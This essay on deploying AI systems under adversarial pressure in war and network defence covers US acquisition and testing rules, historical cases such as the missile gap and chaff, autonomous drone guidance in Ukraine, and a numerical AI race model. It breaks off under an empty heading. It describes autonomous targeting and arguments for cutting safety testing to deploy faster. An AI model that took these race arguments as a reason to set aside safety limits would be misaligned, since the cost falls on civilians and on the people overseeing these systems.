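# Deploying AI under adversarial pressure when declining is not an option

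## How safety decisions work when the deployer can say no

An organisation that buys or builds an AI system can normally decide whether to use it. If the system looks unsafe, the organisation can wait, ask for more tests or drop it. In compelled deployment, someone uses a system because an adversary's actions make going without it seem worse than its known or unknown faults. This happens mainly in war and in the defence of computer networks. It matters for AI safety because most methods that governments and companies use to keep unsafe systems out of service depend on somebody being free to refuse.

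Two invented cases illustrate the difference. A hospital is considering an AI tool that spots tumours on scans. It did well in the vendor's trials, but the hospital's radiologists suspect that it misses tumours in older patients. The hospital can postpone the tool for a year while the radiologists go on reading scans as before. The delay may harm some patients if the tool is better than the radiologists think. In the second case, small attack drones are hitting a military base most nights, and a company offers the base an interceptor whose software identifies incoming drones and fires on them. Nobody has properly tested the software against birds, friendly aircraft or the attackers' newest drones. If the commander postpones, the raids will continue, and the attackers, unlike tumours, may respond to the decision by sending more drones once they notice that nothing stops them.

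The West Point law professor Scott Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, describes a similar split between whole sectors. Health care has some of the most mature AI tools of any industry, but practitioners prefer what they know and face liability for harm that comes from relying on AI output outside standard practice. Military officers, by contrast, work in a field where even a marginal advantage can matter, and they plan on the maxim that "the enemy gets a vote". Sullivan also attributes military haste to the fact that other people often bear the consequences of mistakes. Taxpayers fund the failed programmes, and civilians on the battlefield suffer the worst of the errors. The adversary therefore forces only some of the haste, and the rest arises because the military suffers little from its own errors.

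### Standards, thresholds and stages

A *safety standard* is a written requirement that a system, or the process that produced it, must meet before use. For the interceptor, one standard might be that an operator can always stop it from firing. A standard has force because a system that fails it stays out of use until somebody fixes the fault. If the commander will switch the interceptor on even if it fails, the standard doesn't prevent its use. Testing against the standard still has some value because it can reveal faults, and a crew can work around a hazard it knows about.

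An *evaluation threshold* is the level of test performance or evidence that determines whether people may use a system, or under what limits. The hospital might require the tool to find 95 per cent of the tumours in a set of its own old scans. If the tool finds only 90 per cent, it fails, and the radiologists carry on without it. The hospital can set a sensible figure because it knows roughly how well its radiologists do on their own. On the base, going without the interceptor means accepting whatever damage the drones do, and the attackers can change that from one week to the next. An interceptor that stops half of the drones might fail a peacetime test and still be much better than no interceptor.

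For AI systems, the threshold for deployment often depends on argument as well as test scores. Pentagon testers have begun to use the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a given range of conditions. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that the US services have no common rule for how much risk is acceptable or how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's case. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team, by June 2026, to develop a single framework for assessing AI models.

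*Staged deployment* means expanding use in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. The hospital could run the tool silently beside its radiologists for three months, then let one department rely on it, then the rest. It can stop or go back at any step. This makes the early steps worth taking, because a bad result in one department changes what happens in the others. The base could also test one interceptor at one corner of the perimeter for a month, but drones would meanwhile keep coming in at the other corners.

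### The ordinary military route

Armed forces have ways of saying no, and the American ones are unusually well documented. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025, buys equipment through several "pathways", and major weapons go through the longest one.

The route begins with a requirement, a statement of what the new system must do, such as stopping drones of a certain size at a certain distance. For 22 years the services set requirements under a joint system called JCIDS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered it abolished on 20 August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, and the services now set their own requirements.

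The next stage is testing, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and government engineers first run *developmental tests* to get feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. For the interceptor, that would mean firing it at target drones on a range, finding out why it misses and changing the software. Government testers then run *operational tests* under realistic conditions to find out whether the system is effective and suitable for its users. They usually test units from a small first production run, before the department commits to full production. *Live-fire tests* examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does.

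The last step is the fielding decision, when an official called the milestone decision authority reviews the test results and can approve the system or hold it back. For major programmes, the law also requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services, to approve the operational test plan, so programme managers do not choose how hard their own test will be.

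This process is slow. In June 2025 GAO reported that 79 major programmes would take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. The average was still 12 years in GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, when the services had not finished rewriting their policies. Programme offices often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO partly disagrees, saying that the problems usually start with optimistic assumptions at the outset and that testing reveals them. If that is right, cutting tests would save some time but leave many of the faults in place.

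The Pentagon's leaders have nevertheless decided to accept less testing in exchange for speed. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said the department would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, and operational risk is the chance that troops go without something they need. His memorandum that month called for less test oversight. Earlier that year he had ordered the independent test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished testing or cancellation. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff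 had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO has not identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, so for now the known effect is a higher risk of such faults.

Hegseth went further with AI in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. He described military AI as a race and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asked for arrangements with vendors that would put the newest models into service within 30 days of public release. Courtney notes that the security approval a model needs to run on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. The memorandum applies the base commander's reasoning to routine purchasing across a whole department, most of which is not under attack on any given day.

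### The urgent-need process

The urgent-need process is a separate, older route for quickly acquiring equipment that forces in combat or under threat say they need now. The American version is based on DoDI 5000.81, an instruction that took effect on 31 December 2019 and has so far remained in force despite Hegseth's overhaul. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprinted it word for word on 9 December 2025, a month after the overhaul, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no newer version. The instruction still sends joint requests through JCIDS, which the Defense Department has since replaced.

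The process covers equipment that the department can field in less than two years, at a cost of up to $525 million for research, development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. For the drone interceptor, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The base's command submits an urgent need. The Joint Staff validates joint requests, and each service validates its own.
2. A programme manager, appointed for the purpose, compares possible solutions. The comparison has to include the safety risks of each one and also the risk to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives by the date the commander has set.
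3. The milestone decision authority checks that the preferred solution can reach the field within two years, needs no substantial development, uses proven and available technology and suits a fixed-price contract. The same official can grant exceptions to all four conditions.
4. Testers assess the interceptor under an abbreviated plan. The full test and evaluation master plan of the ordinary route is generally unnecessary.
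5. The milestone decision authority decides, after consulting the users, which faults the maker must fix first and which risks the force will accept. The maker need not have fixed every known fault before deployment, and that includes safety faults.
6. The crews receive the interceptor together with information on its known hazards, so that they can adapt their tactics. An assessment in the field follows.
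7. Within a year of the interceptor entering service, an official is appointed to review its record, including mishaps, and to recommend scrapping it, keeping it for the current conflict or moving it into the regular budget. If the force keeps it only for the conflict, officials must renew that decision at least every two years.

The second step formalises compelled deployment by requiring an official to record both the danger of the system and the danger of not having it. The process shortens paperwork, reviews and test planning, and leaves part of the learning until after deployment. Officials can still say no in several ways. The milestone decision authority can conclude that the interceptor will not be ready in time and choose a partial solution, or move the programme to another pathway. Software still needs security approval, although officials can speed that up or make it temporary.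 Officials are not supposed to use the urgent process if normal budgeting could deliver the equipment within an acceptable time.

Fast buying can still include careful testing. GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the habits of leading companies, such as bringing testers in early, testing in repeated cycles and listening to users throughout. The policies for urgent needs and for software came closer to those habits than the policies for major weapons did. AI fits the conditions of being "available" and "proven" awkwardly. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is "available", since anyone can buy access to it. Whether it is "proven" depends on the job, and success at writing code or summarising reports is weak evidence that it can pick out drones at night.

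### Who declines, and who defends

So far, "saying no" has meant a decision by the *deployer*, the organisation that would use the system. For example, the commander can leave the interceptor in its crate, or allow it to track drones but not to fire. The deployer knows the mission and the threat best, but often knows less than the maker about how the system fails.

A *supplier* can also decline a customer's use, through contract terms or by refusing to sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted what the US military could do with them. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk because of those restrictions. Less than a day later, Sullivan writes, US forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran. The military can evidently use a supplier's product despite the supplier's objection, at least for a while.

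Lastly, a *model* can decline a task. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and it decides request by request during the work, usually based on little more than the conversation and the files it has been given. An engineer who asks for help with malicious code while responding to a break-in can look much like the attacker. Each of these refusals is separate from the others, so a commander who has accepted every known risk may still find that the contract forbids the use or that the model refuses the task.

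"Defender" covers armed forces under attack or credible threat of attack, as well as the people who run computer networks, hospitals and power grids when attackers target them. The hospital that could safely postpone its tumour tool might find criminals moving through its network a month later. It might then be offered an AI tool that disconnects infected machines without human approval. The tool might stop the intruders, or it might cut off a patient monitor. The hospital's managers would face the same problem as the commander but have no equivalent rulebook, and patients could sue them if they chose badly.

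Military decisions are also harder for outsiders to inspect. Sullivan lists secrecy rules and limits on government liability among the reasons. Most US executive agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes, the Defense Department does not have to. When the department says that an adversary left it no choice, outsiders often lack the information to check that claim.

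## Is declining really impossible? The argument from the adversary's actions

A commander who says that the enemy has left no choice is making several claims at once. The full argument for compelled deployment has five premises:

1. The adversary has a dangerous capability, or soon will.
2. Going without the system means serious loss.
3. Nothing else will cover the gap in time.
4. The system as it stands does better than no system, counting its own failures.
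5. There is no time to improve it first.

If all five are true, declining is worse than going ahead. If even one is false, the defender can do something else, such as wait, buy different equipment or fix the system before using it.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If an official is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are independent, the official should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five hold (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice the doubts tend to be related, since one wrong report about the enemy can both exaggerate the expected loss and make the available time look shorter. The official may still decide to deploy at 33 per cent because the system is cheap and its faults look tolerable, but that is an ordinary gamble that the official could decline.

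The commander of a base under nightly drone attack could support most of the premises with evidence. Wreckage shows that the attackers have drones, and damage reports show how much harm the raids do. Delivery dates for guns and nets show whether other defenses will arrive in time. A trial against captured drones, birds and friendly aircraft would show whether a new interceptor does more good than harm, and the maker's engineers can estimate how long a repair would take. There is much less evidence when the threat is still a forecast.

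### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have a large ICBM force well before they did. They had little evidence either way, because foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no secret military source with access to the missile programme. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing missiles.

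In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird compare US agencies' 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers. The Air Force expected about 200 by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between. Every forecast was too high, and the highest came from the service whose budget stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. In a reassessment from that year, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian in *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies could not positively identify any operational Soviet launch site apart from the test range.

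That failure didn't show that there were no missiles, because they might have been somewhere nobody had looked. To rule out a large force, analysts needed to see nearly every place where one could be. Satellites gradually made that possible. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas, and *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) lowered the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. One of his four reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which he took as a sign of a substantial missile force.

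Bird and Bird conclude that by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap favoured the United States. Washington had by then started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The fear was premature, though not baseless. A later estimate, also from the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. A claim that the enemy "soon will" have something should therefore include a date. A threat four years away leaves time for considerable testing, since even the American urgent-need process allows up to two years.

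An AI threat is harder to check than a missile threat, because a missile needs a launch site that a satellite can photograph, while targeting software leaves no such trace until somebody uses it. Engineers can take apart a crashed drone to find out what its software does, but they can learn much less from a rival's speeches and demonstrations, which resemble the evidence that misled American analysts in 1960.

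### Chaff, and the enemy's reply

Even when a threat is real and harmful, using a defence against it can be a mistake, because the enemy will respond. In early 1942 British scientists secretly tested a way to protect bombers from German radar. Crews would throw out bundles of metal-backed paper strips, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength. A strip of that length reflects radar waves strongly for its size, so a bundle weighing a few pounds produced an echo much like a bomber's. The British called the strips Window, and the modern name is chaff.

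Radar helped the Germans aim anti-aircraft guns and guide fighters to the bombers, and the strips were cheap. Under the five premises, Britain should have used them as soon as factories could produce them. The bomber crews wanted to, but Fighter Command, which defended Britain against air attack, objected that the Germans would pick up the strips, copy them and blind British radar in the next bombing campaign.

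In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill describes how a staff conference settled the dispute on 22 June 1943. The German bomber force had declined and the British one had grown, so chaff would now help Britain more than Germany. Experts expected chaff to cut British bomber losses by more than a third. The conference still postponed using it until the Germans could no longer harm the Allied operations in Sicily by copying it, and gave high priority to countermeasures at home. The Royal Air Force (RAF) first dropped chaff over Hamburg on 24 July 1943. For some months, Churchill writes, bomber losses fell to nearly half.

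IEEE AESS's *History Column* (2020) recounts that German scientists had invented chaff independently and that Hermann Goering, the head of the air force, forbade its use for reasons very similar to Britain's. British secrecy therefore protected less than Fighter Command supposed. *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a wartime German account, dates a conference on countering chaff to 19 January 1942. Churchill thought Britain had released chaff at about the right time, but he was judging his own decision and admitted that people still argued about it. The delay harmed bomber crews and benefited people in British cities, who might otherwise have faced worse raids.

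Both governments judged that a device that worked well could leave them worse off once the other side had it too. The fourth premise should therefore cover the enemy's likely response as well as the system's own failures. Drones with new targeting software carry the same risk, because some will come down intact on enemy ground.

### Poison gas

Armies on both sides in the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefields of Europe. According to American Heritage, the United States had 146,000 tons, twice Germany's stockpile and twenty times Japan's. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China, so the restraint did not extend to enemies who could not retaliate with gas.

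British and American policy was to use gas only in retaliation. In May 1942 Churchill publicly warned Hitler that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against Russia. Roosevelt sent Japan a similar warning the next month. In *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, the historian Richard Overy lists occasions when the Allies considered going further. Churchill contemplated using gas against a German landing in southern England in 1940. British and American planners discussed it for the invasion of France in 1944, to reduce casualties and speed the advance, and in 1945 for the islands of Japan. In each case somebody could argue that gas would save their own soldiers' lives.

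Historians disagree about why the restraint held. Overy points out that fear of retaliation, the obvious explanation, did not stop either side from bombing cities. Law and moral disgust had some influence, though the United States had not ratified the 1925 agreement against gas, and its air force killed about 80,000 people in one night of bombing Tokyo. Overy suspects that Britain and the United States might have used gas if they had believed it necessary.

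The Allied cases from 1944 and 1945 are weak evidence about real desperation, since the Allies were winning. Germany is a better test because it was losing. It had thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun, against which its enemies had no good protection, and did not use it. Even the prospect of destruction evidently does not always compel a government to use such a weapon, though Germany may have held back more from fear of Allied retaliation than from scruple.

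This kind of restraint depends on each side being able to tell what the other has done. That was sometimes difficult even with gas. The Allies, for example, lacked firm proof that Japan had used it in China. It would be harder with AI weapons, because a soldier who survives a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target. A threat to retaliate only against autonomous attacks would therefore be hard to carry out.

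### Brimstone

There are often more options than using a system as it is or going without it. Brimstone is a British air-launched missile that the RAF ordered for destroying columns of tanks. It entered service in 2005. The crew fires it towards an area, and the missile searches with its own radar, compares the echoes with stored patterns for armoured vehicles and selects a target without further human help.

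In Afghanistan, British crews faced small groups of insurgents, often in a pickup truck or on a motorcycle and close to civilians. The rules of engagement required a person to identify the target and direct the weapon onto it, so the RAF did not use Brimstone's autonomous mode there. Under an urgent operational requirement, the British counterpart of the American urgent-need process, the manufacturer MBDA added a laser seeker to existing missiles. A person could now hold a laser spot on one vehicle, and the missile would home in on the reflection. RAF crews were firing this dual-mode version in Afghanistan by 2009. They could still select the autonomous mode. In September 2011, Tornado aircraft fired radar-guided Brimstones at an armoured force in Libya, in conditions much closer to those the designers had expected.

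The RAF had time for this because its aircraft carried other weapons and laser guidance was a mature technology. A commander with no working defence against drones has less time. Suppose that drones cause an average of four casualties a month at the base. The interceptor would reduce that to two, but a fault would cause it to hit friendly aircraft, adding half a casualty a month on average. Engineers need two weeks to repair the fault. Waiting for the repair would lead to about 0.75 more casualties than deploying the faulty interceptor immediately. The repaired interceptor would then prevent 0.5 more casualties a month than the faulty one, so it would make up for the delay about six weeks after the repair.

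That calculation assumes the engineers cannot do the repair while the interceptor is in service. If they can, the commander should switch it on now and install the repair later. The commander might also switch it off whenever friendly aircraft are nearby, which could immediately remove most of the danger. To support the fifth premise, an official has to show that improvement would take too long and that no simple limit on use would be enough in the meantime.

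### Jamming in Ukraine

Radio jamming in Ukraine is the strongest case for compulsion. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching video from its camera, and both the video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the picture or the controls. This often happens during the final approach, when the drone is flying low and the signal is already weak.

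Onboard guidance removes the need for radio at that moment. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then finds the same object in each new camera frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The rate depended on the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was one of several causes. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that onboard guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80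 per cent. A unit that needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two.

These are field estimates, not results from a trial in which both kinds of drone flew against the same targets under the same jamming. If ordinary drones do as well as Watling and Reynolds found, the improvement is about two- to fourfold, compared with up to eightfold in Bondar's figures. Even the smaller gain is large for an army short of drones and pilots. The estimates also count hits on the intended target, so we can learn little from them about how often the software drifts to the wrong vehicle or person.

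Russia and Ukraine have both moved toward autonomous targeting. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that finds and selects targets with an onboard computer. Janes (2026) reported on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and its software can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A defence source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but gave no hit rate.

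There are other ways to resist jamming, however. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands, so radio noise has no effect on them. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tactics* cites a Ukrainian commander who says jamming no longer works against these drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russian developers began fitting drones with terminals from the American Starlink satellite network at scale around January 2026, which keeps pilots connected over longer distances.

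The argument that an army is compelled to use AI therefore depends on distance. Near the front, a fibre-optic link can often be used instead, although it adds weight and can snag or break. No practical fibre reaches 200 kilometres, and a satellite link works only as long as its operator permits it. At that range, an army may have no alternative to AI that reliably gets through.

The case also depends on how much the software has to do. Jamming in the last few hundred metres is a reason to let software follow a target that a person has already marked, but not by itself a reason to let it choose the target. A drone that loses contact 100 kilometres from its destination may also have to search for its target, so the pressure for full autonomy is greater. Even then, striking a fixed target such as an oil depot is simpler and safer than striking a moving truck, because planners can choose the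 depot in advance.

An alternative that works today may also stop working. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities every night, typically with 100 to 200 long-range drones, many of them versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed. Ukraine has done well against them with interceptor drones, including some that pilots steer by camera. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist cited by Euromaidan Press, says Ukraine stops 92 to 96 per cent of the petrol-engined models deep behind the front. Russia has responded by shifting production towards jet-powered models. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses*, which draws on an interview with Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, reports that Russia has also begun mounting jammers on some Shaheds to break the link between interceptors and their pilots. The jammers' early results look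 mixed, according to an American analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

Ukrainian firms are preparing for the jammers to improve. One of them, The Fourth Law, has been developing a module that would let interceptors find Shaheds and steer into them autonomously, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Ukraine reached its current interception rate without the module, but it might need it next year. Testing it now, while pilots can still do the work, would be much better than waiting.

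### The dispute over an AI race

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 extends this kind of argument to a whole department. The Department of War (2026) writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its operators intend, though the memorandum does not define the word. The department expects a race in military AI "for the foreseeable future" and infers that "speed wins".

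The strategy's public text offers little support for the five premises. It names no adversary, describes no enemy system, and says the United States already has a lead. It asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and lets a monthly board waive non-statutory requirements. Its seven leading projects range from swarms of weapons to AI agents for office work, and it is hard to see what an enemy could do next month that would make a delay in the office software a serious loss. The strategy's classified annex may contain better evidence about some programmes.

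There is a reasonable case for haste before a war. Armed forces need time to learn to use a new technology, and those that start early can find its faults while nobody is attacking them. A country that waits for certain proof of a threat may face it unprepared. But this argument supports early experiments and more testing, and only weakly supports lower standards for deploying systems.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department will measure success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. This objection is mostly fair, since the strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed. But the strategy also requires measures of "mission impact" which, if officials define them well, could reveal unreliable systems.

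Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, rejects the idea of a race but shares the worry about safety. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that an arms race means abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, typically above 10 per cent a year. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, and a low share of the budget does not rule out fast growth. Scharre's more durable point is that rivals can harm themselves merely by believing in a race. Each may skip tests to field its system first, as game theorists have modelled formally, and both may end up with accident-prone weapons.

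Scharre also takes the pressure for speed seriously. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if a rival handed decisions to "Terminators" that acted faster than people, even if they decided badly. If speed alone won battles, a rival using worse machines could force a more careful opponent to do the same. Whether that happens depends on the task, because a fast, crude program may be better than a person at shooting down a rocket, while a bad decision about where to send an army can lose a war even if it is made quickly.

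Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further than Scharre. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use the claim of a race to set aside risk limits that engineers and governments established long ago. Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the Cold War, Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the risks of ordinary life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West reason that if the United States could set such limits during a nuclear arms race, rivalry with China is no excuse for abandoning them. Unreliable AI could even help China, which could exploit its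 flaws.

The history is good evidence that rivalry and safety limits can coexist, but it is a weaker guide to a battlefield. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, which a government can postpone without an enemy taking advantage. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a sufficient standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The fourth premise, by contrast, compares the system with whatever the defender would have without it, which may be a tired crew with a machine gun. Both tests can be useful, because the comparison shows whether the system helps on average, while a fixed limit can rule out a rare but disastrous failure, such as firing on an airliner.

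Chinese military writing is relevant because American advocates of speed usually have China in mind. Scharre notes that some Chinese authors expect a battlefield "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Others are much less confident. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the authors doubted that their armed forces had the data, networks and testing methods that military AI needs, and worried that commanders could not trust systems that were hard to explain and easy to deceive.

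These articles count against the assumption that China has reliable military AI ready to use and that only caution keeps the United States from matching it. They also suggest that officers on both sides fear the same failures. But they are not enough to predict what Chinese commanders will do. An author who complains about poor data may just want a larger budget, and a government can field a system that its own experts distrust. In 2021 a US national commission on AI predicted that China and Russia would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States.

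### Real, perceived and self-imposed compulsion

Compulsion is *real* when all five premises hold on evidence that an informed sceptic could check. Long-range drones in Ukraine come close to meeting this standard. The jamming is observable every day, the alternatives have known limits, and drones seem to do much better with onboard guidance than without it. How often the software hits the wrong target remains uncertain. Even here, the compulsion applies only to particular drones at particular ranges and does not justify automation more generally.

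It is *perceived* when decision-makers sincerely believe the premises but at least one is false or unsupported. Most Americans who feared the missile gap were sincere. They could not see into the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev was deliberately misleading them. Some also had budgets or elections to win, which made the frightening estimates easier to believe.

Pressure is *self-imposed* when it comes mainly from the deployer's own deadlines, budgets or earlier decisions. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the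 tests. On the public evidence, the Pentagon's target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of release looks similar, because it is tied to American companies' release dates rather than an enemy's actions.

A self-imposed compulsion can become real. If an army stops training interceptor pilots because autonomous interceptors are due next year, and raids start before they arrive, it will have no alternative, even though this was its own doing. The three kinds of compulsion call for different remedies. Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap by showing how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas the V-22's testers needed only a later deadline. A defender under real compulsion has neither remedy and must decide which safeguards to keep while using a system that may fail.

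## How rivalry lowers the safety each side chooses

The commander of the base under drone attack treats the enemy's weapons as a given, but the enemy's engineers are also deciding how thoroughly to test their software while the base's defences improve. When one side cuts testing short to deploy sooner, the other has a reason to do the same.

Political scientists call this problem the *security dilemma*. In 1978 Robert Jervis defined it by observing that many of the means a state uses to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". An interceptor that protects a base also protects the aircraft parked there, which can then bomb the attackers more often. As Scharre explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, making an enemy less secure can make sense because it may deter an attack. But it backfires when the enemy's response leaves both sides worse off. Germany took up chemical weapons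 in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Gas then increased soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

Rivalry puts pressure on safety standards when precautions take time or reduce performance. Two rivals could also respond to each other by only buying more weapons, which would not require either to lower its standards.

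### A race with numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model also fits armies competing to field a new weapon, as long as arriving first matters a great deal. It has four main ingredients:

- *Capability* (c) is a team's skill. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
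- *Safety* (s) is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The *score* is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

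µ determines how far a team can make up for a lack of skill by skipping precautions. When µ is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions ties with a team with the maximum skill that takes full precautions.

Suppose two teams are competing, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning with a system that is certain to work, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. Now one team lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team does the same to catch up. Their chances are equal again, but their systems now work only 90 per cent of the time, so each expects 0.45. Either team can still gain by lowering its safety to 0.8, so the process continues.

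The teams stop lowering safety when both reach 0.5. A team that dropped to 0.4 would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. A team that went back up to 0.6 would also expect 0.24. Both choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff has halved, but neither team is more likely to win than at the start.

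With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en), capped at 1. The reasoning is the same as in the example. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it wins, so its expected loss is ε/n. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss.

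The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

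Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. The model caps enmity at 1, although some governments at war may hate the enemy enough to prefer a shared disaster to its victory.

Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If µ is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

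The effect of information is less obvious, because knowing its own capability gives a weak team reason to gamble but lets a strong one be careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and e is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5, and the rival cannot beat that even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If the rival's capability were 0.75, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be 95 per cent.

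Halving enmity in the first of those cases lets the leader double its safety to 0.6. The rival could still win by lowering its own safety below 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be less than 0.3. If it loses, it can expect 0.3, because the leader's system works 60 per cent of the time and that success is worth 0.5 to the rival.

### When information and safety research help

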